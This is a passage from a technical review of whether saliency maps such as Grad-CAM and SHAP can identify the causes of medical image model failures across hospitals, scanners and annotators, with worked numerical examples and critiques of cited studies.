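Enrichment was more informative about findings that the network had missed, but in the opposite direction from H2. Missed findings had more concentrated maps than correctly unflagged ones, probably because many had real evidence that fell just short of the threshold. The margin already captures most of this. When the researchers refitted the combined model with labels from Stanford, adding enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. They think a hospital with local labels would do better to use them to adjust its thresholds and confidence scores.

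A much smaller study of plant disease also found no useful warning of errors. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) tested whether Grad-CAM highlighted the image borders more when a network misclassified leaves from another dataset. It highlighted them slightly less, but the comparison used six correct and six incorrect predictions, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

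### Why enrichment made the Hanoi results worse

The combined model learned its weights from NIH radiographs:

log-odds that a flag is correct = γ₀ + γ₁*m* + γ₂*g* + γ₃*E*

where *m* is the margin, *g* is the disagreement between the two mirror-image outputs, and each variable is standardized. At the NIH, among flags with similar values of *m* and *g*, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. The weight γ₃ was therefore −0.071.

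In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right. The model still lowered its confidence in them because its weights had been fitted on NIH data, so it ranked some correct flags below wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.023 lower than that of the model without enrichment. Refitting the model on the Hanoi data changed the weight to +0.348, but the improvement was only 0.009 and could have been due to chance.

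"Reversal" may overstate the relation at the NIH. The DenseNet's enrichment score there was 0.484, with a confidence interval that just included 0.5, so enrichment on its own carried almost no information. A slight negative relation became a clear positive one. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change, from 0.496 to 0.600 and from 0.454 to 0.556, so the change was not specific to Grad-CAM.

Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of the change came from differences in the mix of findings at each hospital. Suppose a network flags an enlarged heart 100 times, always with high enrichment, and thickening of the lung's lining 100 times, always with low enrichment. The table shows what happens if only the share of correct flags differs between hospitals.

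| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged-heart flags that are correct | 30% | 70% |
| Thickened-lining flags that are correct | 50% | 30% |
| AUROC of enrichment, all flags together | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Enrichment predicts errors at hospital A and correct flags at hospital B, yet within either finding it does not predict whether a flag is correct. The real data look similar. Within individual findings, the DenseNet's median score was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

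The labels and the images differed too. Software had extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, so some of the supposed false positives there were probably real findings that the labels missed. In Hanoi, five radiologists had agreed on each label. The X-ray beam passed from back to front in all the Hanoi radiographs, but from front to back in almost two in five of the NIH test radiographs. The study can't show how much each difference contributed.

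Enrichment is also a crude way to summarize a map. A map that highlights the left lung when the disease is in the right lung can have the same enrichment as a perfectly placed map. The researchers acknowledge that another summary, such as the disagreement between explanation methods, might work better. They did not test how radiologists would use the maps.

The networks were classifiers, so the numbers do not apply directly to segmentation, but the same difficulty could easily arise there. If a lesion segmenter marks healthy brain tissue as a lesion, its saliency map will probably highlight brain tissue, just as it would for a real lesion.

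### Monitoring a whole population

The maps did not identify wrong flags, but they did change between hospitals. For the DenseNet, H1 held within individual findings. Enrichment fell for five of the six findings with enough flags to compare at Stanford and for four of ten in Hanoi, and it rose for none. These changes disappeared when the researchers pooled all the findings, because the hospitals had different mixes of findings. For the transformer, pooled enrichment rose at Stanford, while in Hanoi enrichment rose for some findings and fell for others.

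Monitoring each finding's maps separately could therefore have revealed a change, but not whether the network was performing worse. In Hanoi, the DenseNet's maps became less concentrated for some findings, yet its average AUROC for recognizing findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because the labels were cleaner.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method for detecting such changes without labels. The method computes SHAP values for held-out data from the old source and for data from the new one, then trains a second model, the detector, to tell which source each set of SHAP values came from. If the detector does better than chance on examples it has not seen, that is a sign of a shift, and its weights show which features the original model now treats differently.

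The method is unaffected by changes in features that the model does not use, because their SHAP values stay at zero. It can also detect changes in how features relate to each other. In one experiment, a model learned to predict the product of two unrelated features, and the correlation between them was then raised from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each feature separately found no change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, but tests on the SHAP values clearly detected it.

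Simpler monitors sometimes did just as well. In another experiment, the researchers gradually added people from a group absent from the training data. The share of new people had a correlation of 0.98 with the explanation monitor's output and 0.99 with a direct comparison of the input data. The explanation monitor's main advantage is that it relates the change to the features the model uses.

The monitor can raise an alarm even when the model is as accurate as before. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly adds two features. In the training data, the first feature lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. With the old background, the average credit for the first feature rises by 1 and the average for the second falls by 1, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the model still adds the features correctly.

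Errors can also increase without triggering an alarm. If only the relation between the inputs and the correct labels changes, the model's outputs and explanations stay the same. For example, if the second hospital's images resemble the first's but its radiologists draw wider outlines, the lesion segmenter's Dice score falls, but a monitor that uses only the images, predicted masks and saliency maps cannot detect the drop.

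Mougan and colleagues therefore do not claim to predict a loss of performance. They tested the method only on tabular data and leave its use on images as an open question. A column in a table, such as age, means the same thing in every row, but a pixel may show a lung in one radiograph and a shoulder in the next. An image monitor therefore has to summarize each map first, for example by its enrichment, and the summary may miss the change that matters.

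Other studies have monitored explanations over time. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* applied SHAP to a model of emergency department admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic and averaged each feature's importance over fixed periods. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) notes that the studies of this kind it reviews all used tabular data, and that none measured whether an alarm based on explanations came before the model failed. A hospital would need to know this before relying on such an alarm.

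### Explaining the error instead of the output

SHAP can explain a model's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, instead of the prediction itself. The credits add up to the difference between the loss on one case and the average loss with the background. A feature gets negative credit if it improved the prediction and positive credit if it worsened it.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used this in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), first released as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), to monitor a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. To imitate a common data error, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the records. The model's overall loss did not reveal the problem, but the credit for the "room 6" feature changed abruptly when the swap began. The same kind of plot also revealed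 a real fault in the hospital's records and a feature whose effect on the loss changed gradually.

Such an error can be hard to see in the overall loss. Suppose procedures take four hours in room 6 and two hours elsewhere, and the model predicts exactly that. The loss is the squared error, and the background is a procedure in another room. For a procedure in room 6, the loss is 0. Without the room label, the model would predict two hours and the loss would be 4, so the label gets a credit of −4. After the swap, a two-hour procedure from room 13 is labeled "room 6". The model predicts four hours, and the label gets a credit of +4. If the two rooms handle 2% of all procedures, the average loss rises by only 0.08, which could easily be lost in ordinary variation.

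Unlike an explanation monitor without labels, this method can detect that a feature has begun to cause errors, but it requires the correct answers. A hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as it ends, but a radiologist has to draw the correct outline of a lesion. For the lesion segmenter, the nearest equivalent would be to have radiologists outline a sample of scans and use the Dice score against those outlines as the SHAP payoff.

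Even then, someone has to find out why the feature began to cause errors. The credit for "room 6" would change in much the same way if the hospital had moved its long procedures to room 13. Correcting the labels would fix the swap, but a real move would require retraining the model. The hospital would have to check its records or ask its staff to find out which had happened.

Researchers sometimes skip this step when they interpret saliency maps. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) compared a DenseNet and a ResNet trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, another collection of chest radiographs. The ResNet transferred more reliably. For pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps concentrated on the upper right lung, while the ResNet's were more spread out. The paper links the concentrated maps to where medical procedures had caused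 pneumothorax in the CheXpert patients, and concludes that the DenseNet had learned a spatial shortcut that failed on different patients.

The DenseNet may have relied on location, but the maps would look similar if it had learned a real sign of pneumothorax that often appears in the upper right lung and is harder to see in the new images. If it relied on location, it should mainly miss cases elsewhere in the chest, but if the sign is harder to see, it should also miss many in the upper right lung.

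## Why a saliency map does not determine the cause of a segmentation failure

The DenseNet's pneumothorax maps fitted two explanations, a spatial shortcut and a real sign that was harder to see in the new images. Maps of a failed segmentation are ambiguous in the same way. A more faithful map would not remove the ambiguity, because of what goes into the calculation:

map = Φ(*f*, *x*, *s*, *b*)

Φ is the explanation method with its settings, such as the layer for Grad-CAM. Its inputs are the trained network *f*, the image *x*, the target score *s* and, for SHAP, the background *b*. The scanner, the patients and the radiologists can influence the map only by changing one of these inputs, usually the image.

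Two situations in which all of these inputs are the same therefore give the same map, apart from random variation when SHAP samples groups of regions. If the network fails for a different reason in each situation, the map does not identify the cause in the statistical sense, because anyone who names the cause from the map alone must be wrong in at least one of the situations.

The map also adds no information about the cause beyond what is already in the image, the network and the user's settings. It can still help people notice something in the image that they would have overlooked, such as the laterality marks in the COVID-19 radiographs.

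### A faint lesion with two possible causes

Suppose the lesion segmenter computes a score for each pixel by subtracting 30 from its contrast, which is how much brighter the pixel is than the surrounding tissue. It labels the pixel "lesion" if the score is above 0. Lesions on the first hospital's scans typically have a contrast of 40, so the segmenter finds them. A lesion on a scan from the second hospital has a contrast of 20, so the segmenter misses it.

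Perhaps the second hospital's scanner halves the contrast of every lesion, or perhaps it works exactly like the first hospital's but the second hospital's patients have fainter lesions.

| | Scanner halves the contrast | Patients have fainter lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast on the first hospital's scanner | 40 | 20 |
| Contrast on the second hospital's scanner | 20 | 20 |
| Network's score at the second hospital | −10 | −10 |
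| SHAP credit for the lesion | +20 | +20 |
| Network's score if the first hospital rescanned the patient | +10 | −10 |

The cause of the failure is the difference whose removal would restore performance, so the last row shows whether the scanner was the cause. The map can't be used to fill in that row, because the row describes a scan that nobody has made. In the notation of Castro and colleagues, a change in P(*X*|*Z*) and a change in P(*Z*) have led to the same image *X*.

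The cause matters if the hospital is considering repairing or replacing the scanner, because that would help only if the scanner is at fault. But adjusting the images can sometimes fix a failure whose cause is unknown. For example, software that doubled the contrast of every lesion would let the network find this one whether or not the scanner is at fault.

A real scanner that weakened the contrast of lesions would probably also weaken other contrasts, such as the one between grey and white matter. A radiologist who noticed this would have some evidence that the scanner caused the failure. But that evidence would come from the image and from knowledge of how scanners behave, and a saliency map of the lesion score might not show it.

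### Changing only the reference mask

In the earlier example of the generous radiologist, the Dice score fell from 0.90 to 0.80 although the network produced the same mask from the same image. The saliency map for that mask would also be identical.

Castro and colleagues suggest testing whether one thing causes another by imagining an edit to the first and asking whether the second could change. Editing a scan can change the mask that a radiologist draws on it, but the scan stays the same if the mask is redrawn. A hospital's way of drawing masks can therefore affect the saliency map only through the user's choice of target pixels, not through the image.

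This concern is practical as well as logical. *Rethinking Generalization* (Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues, 2022) examines how annotation style affects medical image segmentation.

### Comparing many maps across hospitals

A hospital has thousands of scans, so it can compare many saliency maps instead of relying on one. This reduces the influence of chance and can reveal a systematic change, as it did for several findings in the chest radiograph study.

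But if every lesion at the second hospital has a contrast of 20, the hospital's whole collection of scans can look the same whether the scanner or the patients are responsible. The maps and any statistics computed from them are then also the same in both cases, so collecting more scans does not help identify the cause.

Comparisons between real sites are also hard to interpret. Chapagai and colleagues found that the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps peaked inside the radiologists' marks for 48.7% of findings at the NIH and 32.7% in Hanoi. Yet the network was better in Hanoi at ranking radiographs with a finding above those without it. The mix of marked findings differed between the sites, which may explain part of the drop in the maps. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a study by Mamun and colleagues with nearly the opposite result. At a new site, the share of the map inside the lungs stayed largely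 stable while the network's probabilities became less accurate.

Comparisons are more informative when we know how each scan was produced. Suppose the second hospital has two scanners, and lesions get low attribution scores only on scans from one of them. That suggests the scanner is the cause, provided that both machines serve similar patients. If the hospital sends its older patients to one machine, age could equally explain the difference. In either case, most of the evidence about the cause comes from the hospital's records. The average contrast of the lesions would probably show the same pattern as the maps.

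### Explaining the loss

SHAP can also explain a model's loss, as it did for the swapped operating rooms. The loss depends on the reference mask, so a SHAP map of the loss can change when a radiologist redraws that mask.

The two versions of the faint lesion still give the same result, because the network, the image and the reference mask are the same in both. The radiologist sees the same scan in each version and can draw the same outline.

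A disagreement about the outline can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the second hospital's masks include a faint rim that the network leaves out. The radiologists there may draw more generously than those at the first hospital, or their patients may have lesions with wide, faint rims that the first hospital's radiologists would also have included. A map of the loss cannot distinguish these causes because it uses only the existing masks. To tell them apart, someone has to ask the first hospital's radiologists to outline the same scans.

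### Adding expert knowledge

An expert can resolve the ambiguity with information that the map lacks. For example, a physicist who has measured the second scanner may know that it halves the contrast of lesions. Castro and colleagues write that people can generally work out causal structure only if they know the data's background. They list the details to look for, including how a hospital selected its patients, which devices and protocols it used, and how its staff made the annotations.

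It is riskier for an expert to judge from the map alone whether the network is using the right parts of the image. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses suppressor variables to show why. A suppressor is unrelated to the correct answer, but it helps a model remove unwanted variation from a feature that is related to it.

Suppose the brightness of a lesion is the sum of a disease signal and an offset from the scanner, and healthy tissue shows only the offset. A network that subtracts the healthy tissue's brightness from the lesion's recovers the disease signal exactly on any scanner. The table shows the credits SHAP assigns relative to a background with an average disease signal of 10 and an average offset of 50.

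| | Scan from the first hospital | Scan from the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Disease signal | 30 | 30 |
| Scanner offset | 50 | 90 |
| Brightness of lesion | 80 | 120 |
| Brightness of healthy tissue | 50 | 90 |
| Network's output | 30 | 30 |
| Credit for lesion | +20 | +60 |
| Credit for healthy tissue | 0 | −40 |

On images from the new scanner, the saliency map shows healthy tissue as very important, although the network has handled the change perfectly. A radiologist could easily mistake the healthy tissue for a spurious cue. But if engineers then retrained the network to ignore it, the network's output would vary with the scanner's offset, and it would perform worse.

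The map is faithful here, since brightening only the healthy tissue would lower the output. Changing the scanner, however, brightens the lesion and the healthy tissue together and leaves the output unchanged. A saliency map describes the effect of changing parts of an image, so it does not determine whether a failure under distribution shift was caused by a change in the scanner, the patients or the annotators.

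Haufe and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation is not enough to diagnose a model, and that interpreting a model requires knowing how the features in its training data relate to each other. If the two regions in the example were unrelated, the same weights would mean that the network was combining separate evidence from each. Haufe and colleagues use small linear models as examples, so their results do not show how often suppressors affect maps of real segmentation networks. However, a convolutional filter can easily learn to compare a spot with its surroundings.

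They also warn that an expert may reject a correct explanation because it involves a real pattern that people have not discovered yet.

### What a map implies about changed images

Suppose the hospital has established by other means that its scanner is slowly losing contrast, and it wants to use a SHAP map to predict how the network will respond. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that the map can be useless for this prediction.

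The theorem covers methods that use a model, a baseline and an example to assign each feature a number. The baseline corresponds to the background in SHAP.

The theorem requires the method to satisfy two of the Shapley value's axioms, linearity and efficiency. Efficiency, which the paper calls completeness, means that the attributions add up to the model's output for the example minus its average output for the baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both axioms. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough that a model's behaviour near the example can change without changing the attributions. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

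The user wants to decide between two claims about the model near the example, for instance that its score rises or that it falls when a feature increases. Sensitivity is the probability of recognizing a rise when there is one, and specificity is the probability of recognizing a fall. For any rule based only on the attributions, the theorem gives

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where each probability is the worst over all the models in question. A person who ignores the map and always answers "rise" already reaches 1, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. So does someone who tosses a coin.

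In a simple example, two networks score a lesion by its contrast alone. The lesion has a contrast of 20, and the background has a contrast of 0.

| Contrast | Network A's score | Network B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 20 (this lesion) | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1 |

SHAP must give contrast a credit of 2 for both networks because of completeness. If the scanner lowers the contrast to 15, A's score falls to 1.5 and B's rises to 3, so the credit does not determine whether the score will rise or fall. The same construction works for any feature in a network that adds up separate functions of its features, because linearity means each feature gets the credit it would get alone.

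Bilodeau and colleagues also apply the result to spurious features, and in their experiments on image data the methods came close to random guessing. The theorem concerns the worst case, meaning that for any given rule there is some model on which it fails. It does not show that such rules usually fail on trained networks, so it does not contradict the studies in which maps helped to reveal a known cue.

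The theorem has other limits too. If the model is known to be linear, the slope can be recovered from the credit, which equals the slope times the feature's distance from the baseline. The theorem also does not cover a plain gradient, because a plain gradient is not complete. The gradient correctly gives the direction in which the output moves when the input changes very slightly, but a new scanner rarely changes an image that little. Ordinary clipped Grad-CAM maps are not complete either, so the theorem does not cover them, but this does not make them reliable for identifying the cause of a failure.

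Once the question is clear, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model repeatedly. To find out how a network responds to a contrast of 15, the hospital can give it images with that contrast.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all functions of some type that give the observed output for the example, then keep only those that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

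SHAP explanations are informative for shallow decision trees, but not when tree depth is unrestricted. Gradients are not informative for differentiable functions in general, but they are if the slopes and curvatures are small enough. The proofs are for tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave the consequences for image classification to future work.

The two networks above show why such assumptions help. If the developer guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per unit of contrast, a score that goes from 0 to 2 over 20 units must rise in a straight line. This rules out network B and means the score at a contrast of 15 must be 1.5. The score at a contrast of 25 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. The map does not contain this guarantee, so the developer has to provide it.

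Even a complete account of the network's responses would not determine the cause of the failure in the faint lesion example. In that example, we already know exactly how the network behaves, but we do not know how the lesion would have looked on the first hospital's scanner.

### A blood-vessel segmenter on a new dataset

Abuzeid, El-Bana and Al-Kabbany (December 2025) reported in *XAI-Driven Diagnosis of Generalization Failure in State-Space Cerebrovascular Segmentation Models* that saliency maps had shown why a segmentation network failed. The network, U-Mamba, is a U-Net-style network with state-space layers, which relate distant parts of the image at moderate computational cost. They trained it to outline blood vessels in CT scans of the head from the RSNA collection. Its Dice score was 0.8604 on these data but only 0.2902 on scans from another collection, TopCoW.

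They made the maps with Seg-XRes-CAM, the variant of Grad-CAM that keeps the gradients local, and averaged them over seven layers of the encoder and decoder. They then turned each map into a mask by keeping values above 0.3, and measured each mask's IoU with the true vessels and with the vessels the network predicted.

| IoU of the map with | RSNA | TopCoW |
|---|---|---|
| True vessels | 0.4671 | 0.1018 |
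| Predicted vessels | 0.5220 | 0.2823 |

Abuzeid and colleagues interpret such pairs by a fixed rule. If both overlaps are high, the network uses the right features. If both are low, its attention (their word for what the map shows) is diffuse or noisy. If the overlap with the truth is low but the overlap with the prediction is moderate, the network has relied on a spurious correlation. They place the TopCoW result in the third category and conclude that the network had overfitted to peculiarities of its training data, such as background noise and slice-thickness artifacts.

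The conclusion does not follow, because the maps explain the network's own prediction. Their target score covered the pixels that the network had labelled "vessel", so the maps would tend to highlight those pixels, especially in decoder layers close to the output, where maps largely repeat the predicted mask. If the predicted mask misses the true vessels, a map that matches it will miss them too.

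The size of the drop fits this explanation. Converting the Dice scores to IoU puts the network's accuracy on the same scale as the maps:

| | RSNA | TopCoW | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice of predicted and true vessels | 0.8604 | 0.2902 | 66.3% |
| The same Dice scores converted to IoU | 0.755 | 0.170 | 77.5% |
| IoU of map and true vessels | 0.4671 | 0.1018 | 78.2% |

The middle row is a new calculation that does not appear in the paper, and it is approximate because the scores are averages. On both datasets, the map's overlap with the true vessels is roughly 60% of the prediction's, so the two overlaps fell by about the same proportion. A wrong prediction alone would produce about this much of a fall in the map's overlap, so the fall is not separate evidence of a spurious correlation.

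We can reproduce the whole pattern in a small example without assuming anything about the cause. Suppose a network predicts 100 vessel pixels, the true mask also has 100, and the saliency map highlights 50 of the predicted pixels, which are correct as often as the other 50.

| Correct pixels in the prediction | Dice | IoU of map and prediction | IoU of map and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
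| 30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The bottom row would count as a spurious correlation under the rule that Abuzeid and colleagues use, but the 70 wrong pixels could come from noise that looks like vessels, unfamiliar anatomy, or a reference mask that covers different vessels.

The real maps' IoU with the predicted vessels was also 46% lower on TopCoW than on RSNA, which makes it harder to argue that the maps stayed consistent with the predictions.

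### Choices that affected the result

Abuzeid and colleagues tried three explanation methods and chose the one whose maps best matched the true vessels on RSNA. The table shows the IoU between each method's maps and the true vessels. The fall is calculated from their reported numbers.

| Method | RSNA | TopCoW | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.0102 | 0.0055 | 46% |
| Seg-XRes-CAM, 2 by 2 windows | 0.1863 | 0.0641 | 66% |
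| Seg-XRes-CAM, single locations | 0.4671 | 0.1018 | 78% |

The network's predictions on RSNA were mostly right, so this choice favoured a method whose maps resembled the predicted mask. Because the researchers selected the method for its match with the anatomy on RSNA, a good match there is weak evidence that the network relied on the anatomy. The size of the fall also varies greatly between the three methods, although they all explain the same network.

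The diagnosis also depends on the threshold. Abuzeid and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the best balance of precision and recall. At 0.2, the TopCoW maps had an IoU of 0.0545 with the true vessels and 0.0913 with the predicted ones. Both are low, so the diagnosis would be diffuse attention. At 0.4, the IoUs were 0.1002 and 0.3489, which would again suggest a spurious correlation.

They also sorted individual slices by whether the segmentation and the map were good or bad. On TopCoW, both were bad in 606 of the 652 slices and both were good in 17, so the two judgements agreed on 96% of slices. We would expect this if the quality of the map mostly reflects the quality of the prediction. In 20 slices the map was good but the segmentation was bad, and the researchers suggest a fault in the decoder. These slices had an average Dice of 0.49, compared with 0.07 for slices where both were bad,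 so many of them may have been less severe failures.

### Several differences at once

Even a perfect saliency map would have left several possible causes of the failure, because the two collections differ in at least four ways. Abuzeid and colleagues carefully measured three of them. Hounsfield units (HU) are the scale of brightness in CT.

| | RSNA | TopCoW |
|---|---|---|
| Slice thickness | 1.114 mm | 0.715 mm |
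| Background noise (standard deviation) | 2.37 HU | 7.96 HU |
| Vessel diameter, average | 2.43 mm | 2.31 mm |
| Vessel diameter, largest | 26.74 mm | 5.93 mm |

Differences in slice thickness and noise are acquisition shifts. The difference in vessel size is at least partly a population shift, because the RSNA scans include large aneurysms (bulges in an artery) and the TopCoW masks mostly show normal anatomy.

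The annotations also differ in which vessels they cover. The TopCoW masks focus on the Circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain, while the RSNA masks range from tiny arteries to large aneurysms. If a network correctly outlines 400 pixels of real vessels but the reference mask includes only 100 of them, Dice is 200/500 = 0.40. The other 300 pixels count as errors, and a map that highlights them is scored as anatomically irrelevant. The paper reports precision and recall for the maps but not for the predicted masks, so it is hard to tell how much these extra vessels lowered the Dice score.

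Average brightness was nearly the same in the two collections, at 41.71 and 42.11 HU. The researchers take this to mean that contrast and brightness were not the main problem. But they measured brightness only between 0 and 80 HU. Vessels filled with contrast agent are usually brighter than that, so the comparison may have left out much of the vessels.

A spurious correlation is still possible. To support that explanation, the researchers would have to identify a cue that predicts vessels in the RSNA scans and show that the network uses it. They could, for example, add noise to RSNA scans without changing anything else. The higher noise in TopCoW could also have damaged the predictions even if the network never used noise as a cue.

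The study shows that U-Mamba transferred very badly between these collections and that the failure was widespread, with only 0.9% of TopCoW slices having a Dice score above 0.65. It also documents important differences between the datasets, each of which could plausibly have caused the failure.

*Dissecting Model Failures in Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Segmentation through Explainability-Driven Analysis* (2026) uses explanations during training. It adds losses based on anatomy and a loss that encourages the network to "look where it predicts", and it reports more reliable segmentation in complex cases. It suggests the same approach for other tasks in which failures are "tied to misallocated attention". The improvement can justify the training method, but it does not show that misallocated attention caused the earlier failures, because the added losses may help for other reasons. Training a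 network to make its saliency map match its prediction also makes a close match weaker evidence that the prediction is right.

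## Evidence that can separate the causes of a segmentation failure

A saliency map does not provide a comparison in which one candidate cause changes and the others stay fixed. To make such a comparison, the first hospital could rescan some of the second hospital's patients, or its radiologists could redraw the second hospital's masks.

### Dividing the loss between two causes

Suppose the hospitals make both comparisons, and their patients turn out to be alike. The Dice scores in this example are invented.

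| Scanner | Radiologists who draw the masks | Average Dice |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital's | First hospital's | 0.86 |
| Second hospital's | First hospital's | 0.60 |
| First hospital's | Second hospital's | 0.70 |
| Second hospital's | Second hospital's | 0.29 |

The total loss is 0.57. Changing the scanner lowers the score by 0.26 if the masks stay the same (0.86 to 0.60) and by 0.41 if the masks have already changed (0.70 to 0.29). The average, 0.335, is the loss due to acquisition. Changing the annotation lowers the score by 0.16 with the original scanner and 0.31 with the new one, so the loss due to annotation is 0.235. These averages are Shapley values with causes as the players instead of image regions, so they add up to 0.57.

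The two changes made separately cause drops of 0.26 and 0.16, which sum to 0.42. The other 0.15 appears only when both changes happen together. The Shapley rule splits it equally between them by convention, and the data do not show that half of it is due to the scanner.

The shares also don't predict how much a repair would raise Dice. From the starting Dice of 0.29, replacing only the scanner would add 0.41, and changing only the masks would add 0.31. A hospital that can afford only one repair should therefore use the table rather than the shares to choose it.

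### Estimating the missing combinations

A hospital usually has only the first and last rows of such a table. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) estimate the rows in between by reweighting the data from the original setting. Their method takes a model, labelled data from both settings and a causal graph, which records which variables directly influence which others. It returns the share of the performance change due to each mechanism, meaning a step in the process that produces the data.

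For example, suppose 80% of the first hospital's scans are sharp, with an average Dice of 0.90, and 20% are blurry, with an average of 0.60. The overall average is 0.84. If 30% of the second hospital's scans are sharp, we can reweight the first hospital's scans to 30% sharp and 70% blurry. The average becomes 0.69, which estimates the Dice score for the second hospital's mix of images with the first hospital's way of drawing outlines.

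Real scans do not fall into two distinct types, so Zhang and colleagues train classifiers to tell which setting an example came from and convert the classifiers' odds into weights. The weight for a change in annotation requires two classifiers. Suppose the two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans. For one example, a classifier given the scan and its mask puts the odds that they came from the second hospital at 6 to 1, while a classifier given only the scan puts the odds at 3 to 1. Including the mask doubles the odds, so the weight for the change in annotation is 2.

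The method assumes that the causal graph is correct, that the data include every variable in it, and that the mechanisms can change independently. It also requires that anything that occurs in the new setting occurs at least sometimes in the old one. If the first hospital had no blurry scans, the method would have none to reweight. This seriously limits the method when a new scanner produces images unlike any in the training data.

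Zhang and colleagues show why the causal graph is necessary with a model that predicts *Y* as φ*X*. In one version of the example, *Y* causes *X*, and the average of *Y* moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, *X* causes *Y*, and the average of *X* moves by the same amount. The squared error increases by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both, but the increase should be attributed to the change in *Y* in the first version and to the change in *X* in the second. In general, the data alone are not enough to determine which variable causes the other.

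The researchers tested the method on three artificial or partly artificial datasets, two of them made of images, where they knew which shifts had occurred. It gave the correct attributions where simpler methods did not. They also removed many older patients from the training data of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. The method attributed 29.5% of the model's performance drop to age. When they added older patients and retrained the model, the drop shrank by 36.6%. The retraining result is good evidence that age mattered, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

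### Scanners and annotators in multiple sclerosis

In December 2025, Gordaliza and colleagues extended this approach to segmentation. In their causal graph, the scanner (*S*) influences the image (*X*) of a patient with multiple sclerosis, and the image and the annotator (*A*) together influence the mask (*Y*). The two mechanisms are acquisition, P(*X*|*S*), and annotation, P(*Y*|*X*, *A*).

The data came from 53 patients at four centres, with lesion masks by seven annotators. In the first experiment, a network was trained on one annotator's masks and tested on the others'. In the second, a network was trained on data from three centres and tested on data from the fourth. The table gives the average contribution of each mechanism to the change in Dice.

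| What changed | Annotation | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In both experiments, the mechanism the researchers deliberately changed got the larger share. They advise hospitals to standardize annotation when annotators differ and to harmonize images when scanners differ. But every spread in the table is larger than its average, so the averages are a weak guide to any single hospital.

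The first experiment also offers a rough check of the method. If all the annotators had outlined the same scans, the method should have attributed nothing to acquisition, because the images would not have changed. It attributed 1.6%, and Gordaliza and colleagues suggest this is because the annotators labelled different subsets of the cases or changed their habits over time. They have not yet tested the method on segmentation data with known contributions.

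The printed formula for the weights may also cause errors. It uses the odds from the classifier given both the scan and the mask, without dividing by the odds from the scan alone. In the example above, this would make the weight for annotation 6 instead of 2, counting a difference between the images as a difference in how the masks were drawn. The software may include this division, but the paper does not say so.

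The study also divides the loss between only two mechanisms, so a difference between the centres' patients would probably count as an effect of acquisition. In the earlier example of the faint lesion, the method would then attribute the failure to the scanner even if the actual cause was that the second hospital's patients had fainter lesions.

### Identifying the kind of shift without labels

Gordaliza and colleagues' method needs reference masks from the new hospital. Roschewitz and colleagues use no labels from the new site, but they test only whether the mix of diagnoses, the appearance of the images, or both have changed.

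*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the usual definitions. Prevalence shift, also called label shift, is a change in P(*Y*) while P(*X*|*Y*) stays fixed, so the proportion of ill patients changes but illness looks the same. Covariate shift, which includes acquisition shift and population shift, is a change in P(*X*) while P(*Y*|*X*) stays fixed.

The method first compares old and new images using the classifier's outputs and, separately, features from a second network trained without labels. If either comparison shows a difference, the method estimates the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs and resamples the old images to match it. For instance, if illness seems to have risen from 10% to 30%, it draws a reference set from the old images in which 30% of patients are ill.

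If the difference in features disappears after this adjustment, the method reports prevalence shift. If the difference remains, the method reports covariate shift, or both covariate and prevalence shift if the adjustment removed a difference in the outputs.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on chest radiographs, mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating known shifts by choosing which images to include. With 500 test images, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time on average. It correctly identified acquisition shifts 89% of the time with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, and the method was correct 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

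The result narrows down what has changed but does not diagnose a failure, because without labels the method cannot show that the change made the model less accurate. For example, when the researchers changed the proportion of women among the chest patients, a test of the classifier's outputs detected fewer than 5% of the shifts. The images had changed, but the predictions may have been as good as before. The researchers acknowledge that the method also cannot separate acquisition shift from population shift. It cannot detect a change in how radiologists draw outlines either, and the researchers tested it only with classifiers.

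### Detecting a bad mask

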